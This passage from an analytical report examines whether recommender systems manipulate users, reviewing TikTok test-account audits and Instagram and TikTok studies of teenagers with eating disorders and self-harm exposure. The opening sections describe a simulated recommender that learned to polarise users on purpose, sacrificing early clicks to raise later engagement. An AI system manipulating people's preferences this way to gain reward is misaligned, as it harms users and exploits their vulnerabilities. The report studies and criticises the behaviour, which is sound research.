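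Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. When partisan users saw an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rose, up to a maximum of 75%. This assumption simplified findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

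To see why the order matters, suppose each right-wing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 1.1, a figure chosen only for illustration. A recommender that shows 30 left-wing articles can expect 12 clicks. One that shows seven right-wing articles first can expect only 0.7 clicks from them, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article to its 75% maximum. The remaining 23 left-wing articles then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of almost 18. A recommender that maximized only the chance of the next click would never show this sequence, because the user is always less likely to click on a right-wing article than on a left-wing one.

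The trained system learned much the same strategy. With left-wing and right-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side they were on, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side, and the second half showing articles they now agreed with more strongly. With centrists, whose preferences it couldn't affect, it recommended what they already liked. It also used the strategy on users with preferences that hadn't appeared in training.

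This is a clear case of sequence-level manipulation, since no article needs to be false or break a rule. But tampering may bring little extra reward. A simple alternative, which chose sources at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards, though its random choices would also have polarised some users by accident. The trained system still learned to tamper every time the researchers retrained it. They acknowledged that the simulation was highly abstract and revealed little about how tampering would appear on a real platform.

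Both studies are early results from small artificial worlds, and later work adds only limited evidence about real platforms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers two reinforcement-learning changes that YouTube tested on live traffic, which shifted watch time by less than 1%. The published plot of the effects spans five days, which would be too short to detect a gradual change in taste. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that content is influencing them and can limit the shift in their opinions by consuming less of it. Luo and colleagues have evidence from a real platform, but they attribute it to the recommender discovering tastes people already had. None of this work shows a deployed recommender changing people in order to profit from the change.

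### The dispute over intent

Whether the ordinary loop counts as manipulation depends on which of Carroll and colleagues' four criteria one requires. One criterion is incentive, which a system has if the behaviour would increase its reward in training. A recommender trained on watch time clearly has an incentive to show whatever holds attention, but it has an incentive to change people only if the change would make them watch more. Even then, it may never learn how to change them.

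Their test for intent is whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. The toy recommender fails this test, since it only reacts to the last round of watch times. The case for intent is much stronger for the tampering system, because it gave up clicks early to gain more later and stopped doing so when a user couldn't be influenced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) defends this kind of criterion as a way to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. A recommender that once happened to show a harmful sequence while exploring would not have intended it.

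Covertness is harder to judge. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is about chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. Most people know that a social media app is designed to get their attention, so the general objective isn't much of a secret. But they probably don't know that tonight's feed is full of dieting videos because they paused on a video on Tuesday.

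To judge whether recommendations harmed someone, we have to ask whether that person would have been better off without them, and it is unclear what they would have had instead. Carroll and colleagues mention a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. Whether a feed looks harmful could depend on which of these it is compared with.

People who call these feeds manipulative can point out that the selection is mostly invisible, that it can exploit a weakness, and that the platform gains from it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) notes that platforms can make money from engagement by selling advertising. Carroll and colleagues report that companies have had to rank angry posts and clickbait lower, which suggests that recommenders may already have learned to exploit people's reactions to such posts. Baron holds that recklessness can be enough for manipulation.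 On that view, a company could be a manipulator if it pursued engagement while knowing the risk to some users and disregarding it.

Others would call the company negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. A company can be negligent without knowing what its feed was doing, if it should have known. This fits a platform that optimised for watch time and never checked what happened to the people who watched most. It also places the responsibility on people who could have acted differently, and avoids arguments about whether a ranking formula can have intentions.

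Someone who can't look away from a distressing video hasn't asked for thirty more. This makes it less convincing to defend the dieting feed by saying that it merely responds to what the user watches. The argument works better as an objection to very broad definitions of manipulation. The same process produces the marathon runner's feed, which few people would call manipulative. Carroll and colleagues also observe that if all deliberate influence were manipulation, software that chose maths exercises to help a pupil learn would be manipulative too.

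Under the working definition, the ordinary loop can manipulate the teenager with the dieting feed but not the runner. Whether the company was negligent or reckless is a further judgement that depends on what it knew. If a recommender had learned to change people's tastes for gain, the stronger accusation that the system itself was manipulating them would be justified, but so far only simulations support it.

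Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering suggests testing for it by comparing a recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations couldn't affect people's preferences. If the two made different recommendations, the actual recommender would be exploiting its influence. Outsiders can't easily run this test because the systems are proprietary, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a company that found manipulation in its own product would have little reason to publish it. Negligence may be easier to establish, since it can rest on internal records of what staff knew and when.

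## What have test-account investigations found, and how far can they be trusted?

Outsiders can't retrain TikTok's recommender to see what it would have shown under other conditions, but they can run test-account audits. Journalists, campaigners and academics have done so since at least 2021, mostly on TikTok. These audits show what the app delivered to an account that behaved in a certain way. Most auditors didn't count how many videos broke TikTok's rules, so it's usually unclear whether moderation failed or permitted videos became harmful in combination.

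### The early investigations

The Wall Street Journal's 2021 investigation used bots to study how TikTok's feed adapts to viewing time. Later investigators used the same idea with accounts that had a registered age of 13, the youngest TikTok allows.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022) used eight such accounts, two each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In each pair, one username was a random female name and the other contained a phrase about losing weight. Researchers scrolled each feed for 30 minutes. They watched each video about body image, mental health, eating disorders or self-harm for ten seconds and liked it, and they immediately swiped past everything else. They counted 595 videos on these topics. A video about suicide appeared within 2.6 minutes, and the accounts with random female names received a video about body image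 or mental health every 39 seconds.

The accounts with weight-loss names received three times as many videos about eating disorders and self-harm as the others, and twelve times as many about self-harm alone. This comparison is a rare attempt to test targeting, since the two accounts in each pair differed only in what their names suggested about the user. But there were only four pairs, and the feedback loop can magnify a random difference in the first few minutes, so some of the twelvefold gap could be due to chance.

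The Center counted every video about weight loss, including healthy advice, and didn't separate recovery stories from posts that promote eating disorders. It argued that researchers often can't tell what a video is meant to do, and that well-meant videos can still cause distress. The count is a reasonable measure of how much of a subject someone sees, but it can't be used to divide the 595 videos into prohibited and permitted ones. TikTok replied that the test didn't reflect how real people use the app.

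Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness*, published in November 2023, found that TikTok's feed could easily draw children who showed an interest in mental health into "rabbit holes" of potentially harmful videos. Some of these videos romanticised or encouraged suicide, which is a moderation problem, while others expressed the kind of sadness that TikTok generally allows. In March 2025, Amnesty asked TikTok what it had changed since then. TikTok listed its well-being measures, but Amnesty said most of them already existed at the time of the research.

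### Amnesty International's French accounts

For *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), Amnesty International repeated the exercise with accounts registered as 13-year-olds in France. In July and August 2025, a researcher ran three accounts by hand for three to four hours each, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping the rest.

TikTok showed all three accounts sad videos within five minutes, before they had signalled any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, almost every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third received them within three hours. TikTok says it breaks up concentrations of videos on subjects such as sadness and hopelessness, but Amnesty International saw no sign of this in the three feeds.

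When someone runs an account by hand, every reaction affects the next recommendation, so it is hard to separate the researcher's influence from TikTok's. A second, automated test largely solved this. The researchers had new accounts replay part of one manual account's viewing history, watching the same videos for the same lengths of time. They waited half an hour for the recommender to update, then collected at least 201 recommendations for each account without sending any further watch or skip signals. They tested five lengths of history, with two accounts for each, and also ran baseline accounts that had watched only harmless videos.

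In one case, sad or depressive videos made up 4.9% of the account's watch history and almost 13% of its next 402 recommendations, or about 50 videos. When such videos made up 7.6% of the history, they made up 16% of the recommendations.

Amnesty International calls this an over-emphasis on sad content, because in each case sad videos made up a much larger share of the feed than of the viewing history. This is open to doubt, because the history percentage counts videos, while the recommender responds largely to watch time. Suppose an account watches five sad 20-second videos twice each and skips 95 others after two seconds. Sad videos are 5% of its history but take up 200 of its 390 seconds of viewing, or 51%. A feed in which 13% of videos are sad would be well below that share. The true share of watch time was probably lower than 51%, since the researcher also watched other mental health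 videos twice, but it must have been well above 4.9%.

The upward trend is more convincing than the ratio. Accounts with more sad videos in their history went on to receive more of them. (The longer histories also contained more of everything, so the test can't fully separate the effect of a sadder history from that of a longer one.)

Accounts that had watched self-harm videos also received more of them, but the response was weaker, possibly because moderation removes more of these videos and leaves fewer to recommend. If so, the test shows amplification most clearly for videos that moderators have least reason to remove. Amnesty International sent its main findings to TikTok, which didn't respond before publication.

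### The Looks Trap

In late 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm (formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate) published *The Looks Trap*, about "looksmaxxing", an online subculture in which young men try to improve their appearance. This can mean exercise and skincare, but some influencers promote dangerous drugs and deliberate injury.

Clubic's *TikTok recommande des vidéos de looksmaxxing qui vantent des méthodes extrêmes* describes how researchers opened six TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, two each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. For an hour they scrolled the For You feed and liked videos about physique, looksmaxxing or self-harm. They then ran ten searches on looksmaxxing, followed accounts in that subculture, and scrolled for another hour, liking only dangerous content. They analysed 6,781 recommended posts, according to UA.News' *Badacze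 twierdzą, że TikTok polecał testowym kontom filmy o samookaleczeniu*.

*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page from the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reports that one test account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. The researchers judged that by the second hour, one post in four broke TikTok's own rules. The accounts also received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations as before.

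That nineteenfold increase is hard to interpret. Between the two hours, the researchers ran the searches, followed the influencers and changed which videos they liked, and any of these could explain it. They had no comparison accounts that carried on as before, and some increase was likely anyway as the feed adapted to the first hour's likes. The ratio also doesn't show how common these posts were, because a rise from 2 to 38 across six accounts and a rise from 20 to 380 are both nineteenfold.

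The Center presents the second hour as a simulation of worsening body anxiety. That hour may fairly represent the experience of a boy who has started looking for this material, but it is weaker evidence about one who never looked for it.

A TikTok spokesperson told WIRED that accounts designed to watch only looksmaxxing do not reflect how teenagers really use the platform, Clubic reports. The company pointed to its moderation, its safety settings for teenagers and its keyword filters for parents. It also said such content is neither unique to TikTok nor popular there, according to UA.News.

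### Two academic audits

Campaign groups test themes that worry them, so it is hard to know from their tests whether TikTok treats those themes differently from others. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok*, ran bots with a range of interests and found strong amplification for all of them, though the degree and pattern varied. Most of the rapid increase typically came within the first 200 videos. As a feed filled with videos that matched a bot's interest, its hashtags became much less varied, although some variety remained.

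The other audits are easier to compare by the number of videos watched than by minutes. If the accounts in *The Looks Trap* each ran for two hours, they received a post about every 6.4 seconds and would have reached 200 posts in 21 minutes. An account that watches 40 videos a day would take five days to reach 200. So a feed reported to narrow in 20 minutes and one reported to take most of a week may have adapted after the same number of videos.

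*Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, the TikTok audit that found so much self-diagnosis and toxic positivity, used the slower pace. For it, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new accounts from 1 to 7 January 2026 and collected 8,727 videos. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases expressing distress and the other half searched for help. None of the accounts searched after that day.

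Each account then followed one of three scripts, none of which used likes or follows. As each video played, a language model judged whether it was about mental health. "Engaged" accounts watched mental health videos for about 32 seconds and skipped others after about seven. "Avoidant" accounts did the reverse, and "passive" accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds.

| Script | Share of the feed about mental health | Videos a day, out of 40 |
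|---|---|---|
| Engaged | about 45% | about 18 |
| Passive | about 16–20% | about 6–8 |
| Avoidant | about 11–13% | about 4–5 |

On the first day, all the accounts had a similar share of mental health videos. That share then rose for several days in the engaged accounts before levelling off, while in the other two groups it dropped sharply on the second day and stayed low.

The initial searches made little difference to the total. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful ones. But the accounts that had searched for help still received some potentially harmful videos, including ones about suicide and self-harm. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* concludes that TikTok treats expressing distress and asking for help as nearly the same interest. We would expect this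 from a recommender that records how long somebody watched but not why.

The audit also claims that a single search has a lasting effect, since the share of mental health videos never fell to zero even for the avoidant accounts. The design doesn't support this claim, because every account searched for something about mental health. We therefore can't tell how many such videos TikTok shows to a new American account that has never searched for any. It could be 2% of the feed or 12%. Exploration and mislabelled videos would also keep the share above zero.

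### How much of it did the rules allow?

*The Looks Trap* is the only one of these audits that separates posts that broke TikTok's rules from those that didn't. Its headline figure, that one post in four broke the rules, is evidence of failed moderation, whereas this report is about posts that pass moderation.

Clubic reports that seven in ten posts in the same hour concerned body image or looksmaxxing. If all the rule-breaking posts, which made up 25% of the feed, were on this theme, permitted posts about it made up another 45%. If some of the rule-breaking posts were about other things, such as self-harm alone, the permitted share was higher, up to 70%. In both cases, permitted posts about looks would have considerably outnumbered prohibited posts. If moderation had removed every rule-breaking post and the recommender had replaced them with unrelated ones, the theme would still have filled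 at least 45% of the feed.

The permitted posts weren't necessarily harmful. Body image is a broad category, and many of the posts may have been ordinary gym videos. The calculation also relies on the Center's reading of the rules, and TikTok's moderators might have judged some posts differently.

Platforms often do seem to draw the line elsewhere. A French mother told Amnesty International that she had spent six months reporting harmful videos about mental health, and that about 90% of the time TikTok replied that they broke no rule. Either most of what alarmed her was permitted, or TikTok's moderators were failing repeatedly. Amnesty International's categories can't settle which, because they separate sad videos from self-harm videos without regard to TikTok's rules.

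Neither of the two academic audits reports what share of videos broke the platform's rules. Baumann and colleagues measured how well the feed matched each bot's interest. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* labelled videos by their likely effect on a viewer. Most of the videos it labelled as self-diagnosis or toxic positivity are probably permitted. The suicide and self-harm group could contain both permitted and prohibited videos, since a video can discuss suicidal feelings without encouraging anyone to act on them.

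### Accounts that like only one thing

TikTok usually objects that nobody behaves like the test accounts, and the objection has some merit. A script that engages with every video on one theme and rejects everything else gives the recommender an unusually consistent signal. Most people watch several kinds of video and tire of a subject, so the 45% in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* is probably higher than the share the same system would show someone with mixed interests.

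Scripted accounts can also understate what real users are shown. Real users save, share and comment on videos, but Amnesty International's automated accounts did none of these. Sad and self-harm videos together never made up more than 21.4% of their feeds, well below the share the manual accounts received. This was partly because some of the original videos were no longer available to replay, but the researchers also suspected that a real person's phone sends TikTok more information than their setup did.

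TikTok's objection is mainly about how common the test accounts' behaviour is among real users. A teenager who is preoccupied with food or feels hopeless might well watch nearly every video on the subject to the end and skip the rest. Even if only one user in a hundred does this, what the feed shows them next matters. The audits show how TikTok responds to such users, but counting them would require records from real users.

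Searches weaken some audits more than others. The second hour of *The Looks Trap* depends on them, while *Deadly by Design* and Amnesty International's manual accounts used none. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, the engaged, passive and avoidant accounts made the same searches, so searching can't explain why their feeds diverged afterwards. An audit that starts with a search may also follow an uncommon route to harmful content. *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most of the English secondary school students who had recently seen self-harm content online had never looked for it.

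An audit can address some of these doubts by including blank accounts, which don't seek out any particular content. The DCU Anti-Bullying Centre (2024) did this when it examined what TikTok and YouTube Shorts recommend to boys and young men. On each platform, it ran one blank account and four that sought out set kinds of content. A blank account gives some idea of what a new user would see without looking for anything, but with only one per platform, chance could strongly affect the results.

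### Many videos, few accounts

The number of videos in an audit can overstate how much evidence it provides. *The Looks Trap* covers 6,781 posts, but they came from only six accounts. Posts in the same feed aren't independent, because each depends on how the account reacted to earlier ones, so a chance event near the start can affect hundreds of later posts. Amnesty International's 402 recommendations at each point have the same problem, since they came from two accounts. Amnesty's published confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty around each percentage, are probably too narrow if they treat those recommendations as 402 separate observations.

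The figures for how quickly something harmful appeared are especially fragile. In *The Looks Trap*, the five minutes and the eight minutes each come from a single account. Suppose any new account has a 10% chance of encountering a self-harm video in its first five minutes. The chance that at least one of six accounts does so is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

and with 30 accounts it is about 96%. The platform would be equally safe in both cases, but the larger study would be much more likely to report that harmful content appeared within five minutes. A median across all the accounts would avoid this problem.

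*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* has five accounts for each combination of search and script, and it reports averages. Its weakness is the labelling. The labeller that identified potentially harmful videos had an F1 score of 64.5%. F1 combines precision, the fraction of flagged videos that really are harmful, with recall, the fraction of harmful videos that get flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

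If precision and recall were equal, each would be 64.5%. About 35 of every 100 flagged videos would be harmless, and the labeller would miss about 35 of every 100 harmful ones. These errors would cancel out in the total, so a count of harmful videos could be roughly right even though many labels were wrong.

The score is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing the model's labels with one person's on 100 randomly chosen videos. About a quarter of all the videos in the audit concerned mental health, so the sample probably included only about 25 of these, and even fewer harmful ones. The model did better at labeling whether a video concerned mental health at all, with an F1 of 77.4%.

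The paper argues that labelling errors matter less when comparing groups, since the same model labelled every feed. This is convincing for the gap between engaged and avoidant accounts, which is far too large for ordinary labelling errors to explain. It is less convincing for the balance of harmful and supportive videos, where the differences are smaller and the labels are less accurate.

Even a well-run audit describes a platform at one moment, because the software and the supply of videos both change. Mosnar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier test-account studies and reported poor reproducibility, with findings that often held only for a short time. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* collected its data in the first week of January, which may be an unusual time for videos about self-improvement and well-being. Its figure of 45%, like Amnesty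 International's 13%, may not hold at other times.

### What holds up

When an account spends longer on a theme, TikTok shows it more of that theme. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence for how large the effect is. Different teams have found the same pattern over several years, by hand and with bots, with and without likes, and for both harmless and distressing themes. The best single piece of evidence is the comparison between engaged and avoidant accounts in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, because the accounts had similar feeds at first and then differed only in how long they watched.

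Permitted videos must account for much of the increase, because the counts include diet tips, sad posts and professional advice on mental health, few of which TikTok would remove. None of the audits measured the permitted share precisely, but the 45% minimum from *The Looks Trap* suggests that it can be larger than the prohibited share.

Less evidence supports the claim that feeds move towards more extreme material. Amnesty International's three manual accounts did receive more videos about suicide as the hours passed. But its automated accounts responded less to self-harm videos than to sad ones, and the rise in *The Looks Trap* followed a change in the researchers' behaviour. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, engaged accounts saw far more videos about mental health than avoidant ones, but the mix of harmful types was fairly similar.

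The audits also provide more evidence about repetition than about the other routes to manipulation. None of them tested whether order matters by showing the same videos in different sequences. On targeting, the results for accounts with weight-loss usernames in *Deadly by Design* suggest that TikTok may respond to signs of vulnerability, but the test used only four pairs of accounts and needs to be repeated with far more.

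## What do the feeds of real users show?

Audits that use test accounts don't measure how real people behave or what they see as a result. Platforms have records that could answer both questions, but they rarely publish what they learn from them.

### Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram

Meta carried out one such study in the 2023–24 school year. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) made it public in October 2025. According to Deccan Chronicle, which reprinted the article, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then examined by hand a sample of the posts these teenagers had seen over three months.

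| Share of posts seen | 223 teens who often felt bad about their bodies | Other teens |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| A broader set of sensitive content | 27% | 13.6% |

Posts counted as "eating disorder adjacent" if they prominently showed certain body parts, contained explicit judgments about body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. The broader set covered what Meta classes as mature themes, risky behaviour, harm and cruelty, and suffering.

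About one in ten posts shown to the 223 was eating disorder adjacent, compared with one in thirty for the others. On average, their feeds were far from saturated with this content, though a few individual feeds could have been. Prevalence across the whole sample can obscure how concentrated the content is among some users. If everyone in the study saw the same number of posts, the overall share would be 4.7%, and the 223, who were 19% of the sample, would have received 43% of all views of this content.

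Instagram's rules did not ban most of this material, although parents, teenagers and outside experts had told Meta they thought it could harm young users. One sentence in the reprint states the opposite, but it contradicts the rest of the article and is probably an error. Meta's researchers found the examples disturbing enough to put a warning on their document.

The researchers wrote that they could not establish "the causal direction of these findings", and that teenagers who felt bad about their bodies might have been looking for such posts. They formed the groups by asking how people felt after using Instagram, not how they had felt before they joined, which makes the direction harder to establish. The posts may have made some of the 223 feel worse, or these teenagers may have felt bad already and paid more attention to posts about bodies, or both.

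Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust and said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The results are compatible with that idea, but the published figures don't separate posts that Instagram recommended from posts that the teenagers had searched for or that came from accounts they followed.

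The broader set is a little puzzling, because a teenager who worries about their body has an obvious reason to linger on pictures of bodies but not on videos of fights. Low mood might draw people to several kinds of upsetting content, or the recommender might treat interest in one kind as a sign of interest in the others, but we can't tell which from the averages.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He mentioned a plan to align what minors see with PG-13 film standards, and said Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers since July 2025. He didn't dispute the figures in his reported comments.

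### What the 98.5% figure means

Meta also found that its existing screening tools could not detect 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study. Meta had built those tools to catch posts that broke its rules, and most of these posts didn't, so the high miss rate doesn't necessarily mean the tools failed. If 15 of 1,000 sensitive posts broke a rule, a perfect detector of rule-breaking would flag those 15 and miss the other 985, or 98.5%.

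The figure therefore doesn't measure how well Meta enforced its rules, which would require knowing what proportion of rule-breaking posts the tools caught. It also doesn't prove that software can't recognise the sensitive posts. The researchers called the result "not necessarily surprising", because Meta had only recently begun to build an algorithm for the purpose. Human reviewers could pick the posts out, which suggests that the tools mainly lacked a label for them and that a better item-level classifier could supply it.

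The figure does show that Meta's existing tools could not have measured these teenagers' exposure shares, let alone limited them.

### The TikTok feeds of people with eating disorders

In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) grouped people by whether they had an eating disorder rather than, as Meta did, by how Instagram made them feel, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. They used data donation to study 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. They modelled how likely each person's feed was to deliver four kinds of video, and how likely the person was to "like" them.

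*How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, an article by a psychotherapist, quotes the differences in delivery:

| Type of video | Increase for people with eating disorders | As a multiple of the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | about 2.5 |
| Exercise | +142% | about 2.4 |
| Dieting | +335% | about 4.4 |
| "Toxic" eating disorder content | +4,343% | about 44 |

The last category covers videos that resemble promotion of anorexia. Its multiple is so large partly because the control group saw hardly any. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) gives absolute numbers for 42 people with eating disorders, who are probably the same people. On average, each received 39 videos promoting eating disorders in a month, out of about 5,900. Dividing 39 by that multiple, 44, gives about one a month for the control group. This is only a rough estimate,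 because the two papers identified the videos differently.

Even among people with eating disorders, exposure varied widely. Videos promoting eating disorders made up 0.3% of the median participant's feed, but 20% of another's.

TikTok prohibits posts that promote disordered eating, so most of these videos were presumably moderation failures. The other three categories must consist largely of permitted videos. Perfect moderation would have removed the toxic videos, but people with eating disorders would probably still have received several times as many dieting videos as the controls.

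In a later review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) report that people with eating disorders were much more likely than people without them to receive dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to engage actively, for example by liking the videos. They take this as a sign that passive signals such as watch time sustain the loop. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent on TikTok, so heavier use doesn't explain the gap, although those with eating disorders found it harder to stop.

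This explanation is plausible, but a small difference in behaviour could also produce a large gap in delivery. In the toy model of amplification, small preferences compound with each update. If people with eating disorders were 1.2 times as responsive to dieting videos as everyone else, eight updates would multiply the odds of receiving one by 1.2⁸, or about 4.3. A slight difference in liking could therefore explain the gap by itself. Likes also record only one kind of behaviour. Someone might never like a dieting video but watch every one to the end, search for more and follow the people who make them.

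*Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) examined the link between engagement and recommendations more directly. According to *Can TikTok exacerbate eating disorders?* (Dolan, 2024), 230 university students reported on the last 20 videos TikTok had recommended to them. Students who engaged more with appearance and eating videos also had more of them in their feeds. But the study measured engagement and recommendations from the same 20 videos. Students who were shown more of these videos had more chances to like them, so some correlation could arise even if likes had no effect on later recommendations. The study also didn't measure watch time.

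### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Few people's online histories have received as much public scrutiny as that of Molly Russell, a British girl who died in November 2017, aged 14. When the inquest ended in September 2022, the coroner concluded that she had died from self-harm while affected by depression and "the negative effects of on-line content".

Walker set out his concerns as coroner the following month in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*. He wrote that the platforms' algorithms had led, in some circumstances, to "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which the platforms had selected and provided without Molly requesting it. He found it likely that the material had affected her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

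Some of Walker's concerns were about the feed as a whole. He objected that the sites normalised her condition "without any counterbalance of normality", and a single post can hardly be expected to provide its own counterbalance. He also took into account that she was already ill and that her age made her vulnerable. Other concerns were about particular items, including graphic or romanticised self-harm and material meant for adults that some sites let a child reach. The report doesn't say how much harm each problem caused, so we can't tell from it what would have happened if moderators had removed every prohibited post.

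Good Law Project, a campaign group, says Molly had viewed thousands of photos that showed or promoted self-harm and suicide. We can't tell from that number what share of her feeds these photos made up, or how many arrived during the binge periods.

The inquest examined only one death, so it can't establish how common such feeds are, and the systems it examined date from 2017 or earlier. But unlike the averages from Meta and TikTok, it gives a detailed account of how repetition, personal vulnerability and failed moderation can occur together in one child's life.

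### Recovery and diet content arriving together

People recovering from eating disorders often describe a feed that mixes what they want with what they are trying to avoid. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, interviewed 17 young women in the UK about TikTok. One thought she had liked someone's recovery video, and now she couldn't stop videos about disordered eating from appearing in her feed. Another said her feed had become either recovery or weight loss.

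Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults who used platforms such as Instagram and TikTok. Saukko, who led the research, writes that participants moved between recovery content and more harmful material, sometimes within minutes. Several said this constant switching made it harder to stop thinking about weight. There is little other evidence that the order of a real feed may matter, and these findings rely on people's own accounts. Participants also valued the platforms, and some saved supportive posts to look at in difficult moments.

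Viewing records support part of this account. Griffiths and colleagues found in *Blurring the Boundaries* that people who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean both counts ranked the participants in exactly the same order. It was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for the total number of videos each person received.

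These are monthly totals, so they don't show whether the two kinds of video appeared in the same session. A person could have seen recovery videos in the mornings and the others at night. The researchers didn't examine the order of the videos, but the University of Melbourne's *TikTok use among people with and without eating disorders* describes a project that includes time-based variables, which could help determine whether the two kinds appeared together.

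A recommender may well bring the two kinds together because the same people watch both. But some individual posts also mix the two. The researchers examined 250 posts labelled as recovery content and found that half contained something that reinforced eating disorders, such as calorie counts or body comparisons. Somebody who asks only for recovery videos may therefore receive harmful material even if the recommender shows them only posts with that label. A better item-level classifier could help prevent this.

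TikTok told LBC that the findings from interviews with young women came from a small number of people, covered a broad range of platforms and did not represent the experience on TikTok (Padgett, *TikTok can trap young people in an 'abusive relationship'*). The sample was small, but the complaint about other platforms is weak, because Parnell and colleagues based their paper on the 17 of their 30 interviewees who discussed TikTok's effects on them. They also acknowledge that users' perceptions can't definitively show how the algorithm works.

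### Did the user or the recommender do it?

In *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*, 51.7% of the TikTok users surveyed said they had encountered content about body image, diet or fitness through the algorithm without searching for it. But people can shape a feed without searching. One of the women interviewed about TikTok sometimes pressed "not interested" on a video, but only after opening the account that had posted it, which may have registered as interest. Another knew that watching such videos would bring her more of them, but found them too compelling to scroll past.

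In cases like these, the user's behaviour drives the feed, but it would be odd to say the user chose the result. To explain why two people's feeds differ, researchers need to separate what each person seeks out from what merely holds their attention, and measure how strongly the recommender reacts to each.

Donated data can help if it includes when each video started, since the gap before the next one gives a rough watch time. Researchers could then compare people with and without eating disorders who had watched dieting videos for equally long. If their later feeds were similar, watch time would explain the overall difference between the two groups' feeds well. If they weren't, the recommender would probably be responding to something else, such as searches or the accounts they followed. This comparison still wouldn't fully separate the user's influence from the recommender's, because earlier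 recommendations determined which videos people had a chance to watch.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) developed a more direct test in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had several bots replay the same real person's viewing history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then kept watching what the person had watched next. The others, the counterfactual bots, instead picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Any difference between the first bot and the others reflects what the person's own choices added after that point.

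Suppose dieting videos made up 30% of what the person went on to watch, 20% of what a counterfactual bot watched, and 5% of what a bot with no history of dieting videos watched. The person's continuing choices would account for the 10-point difference between the person and the counterfactual bot. The recommender's response to the person's past would account for the 15-point difference between the two bots.

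Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan political content, on average, than real users did. The difference was largest for users who watched the most partisan content. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, although the home page changed more slowly. This suggests that users kept watching partisan videos more because of their own preferences than because of the recommender.

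### The amplification paradox

Other audits had found that a bot that blindly follows recommendations tends to reach more extreme material. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) tried to explain why recommendations still aren't the main reason people watch it. In their simulation, recommendations could lead a bot towards niche content, but most simulated users got little value from it and rarely chose it, so the recommender could learn to show it less.

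Suppose a bot and two users get the same recommendations, 10% of which are extreme videos. If the bot picks at random, 10% of what it watches will be extreme. For a typical user, who is only a tenth as likely to pick an extreme video as any other, the share will be about 1%. For an unusual user, who is three times as likely to pick one, it will be 25%. An audit that used only the bot would overstate how much extreme video the typical user watches and understate how much the unusual user watches.

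The paradox is therefore a good reason not to apply results from test accounts to everyone. It is much less reassuring about people with eating disorders, who may be the unusual users. Their donated records show that they receive more of this material, but it is uncertain how much of the difference the recommender causes.

The YouTube results also may not carry over to TikTok. YouTube users usually choose from a list, so they can decline a video without watching any of it, while TikTok starts playing a video before they can swipe away. Videos about dieting and appearance are also much more mainstream than extreme political ones, and people may watch them longer than they want to.

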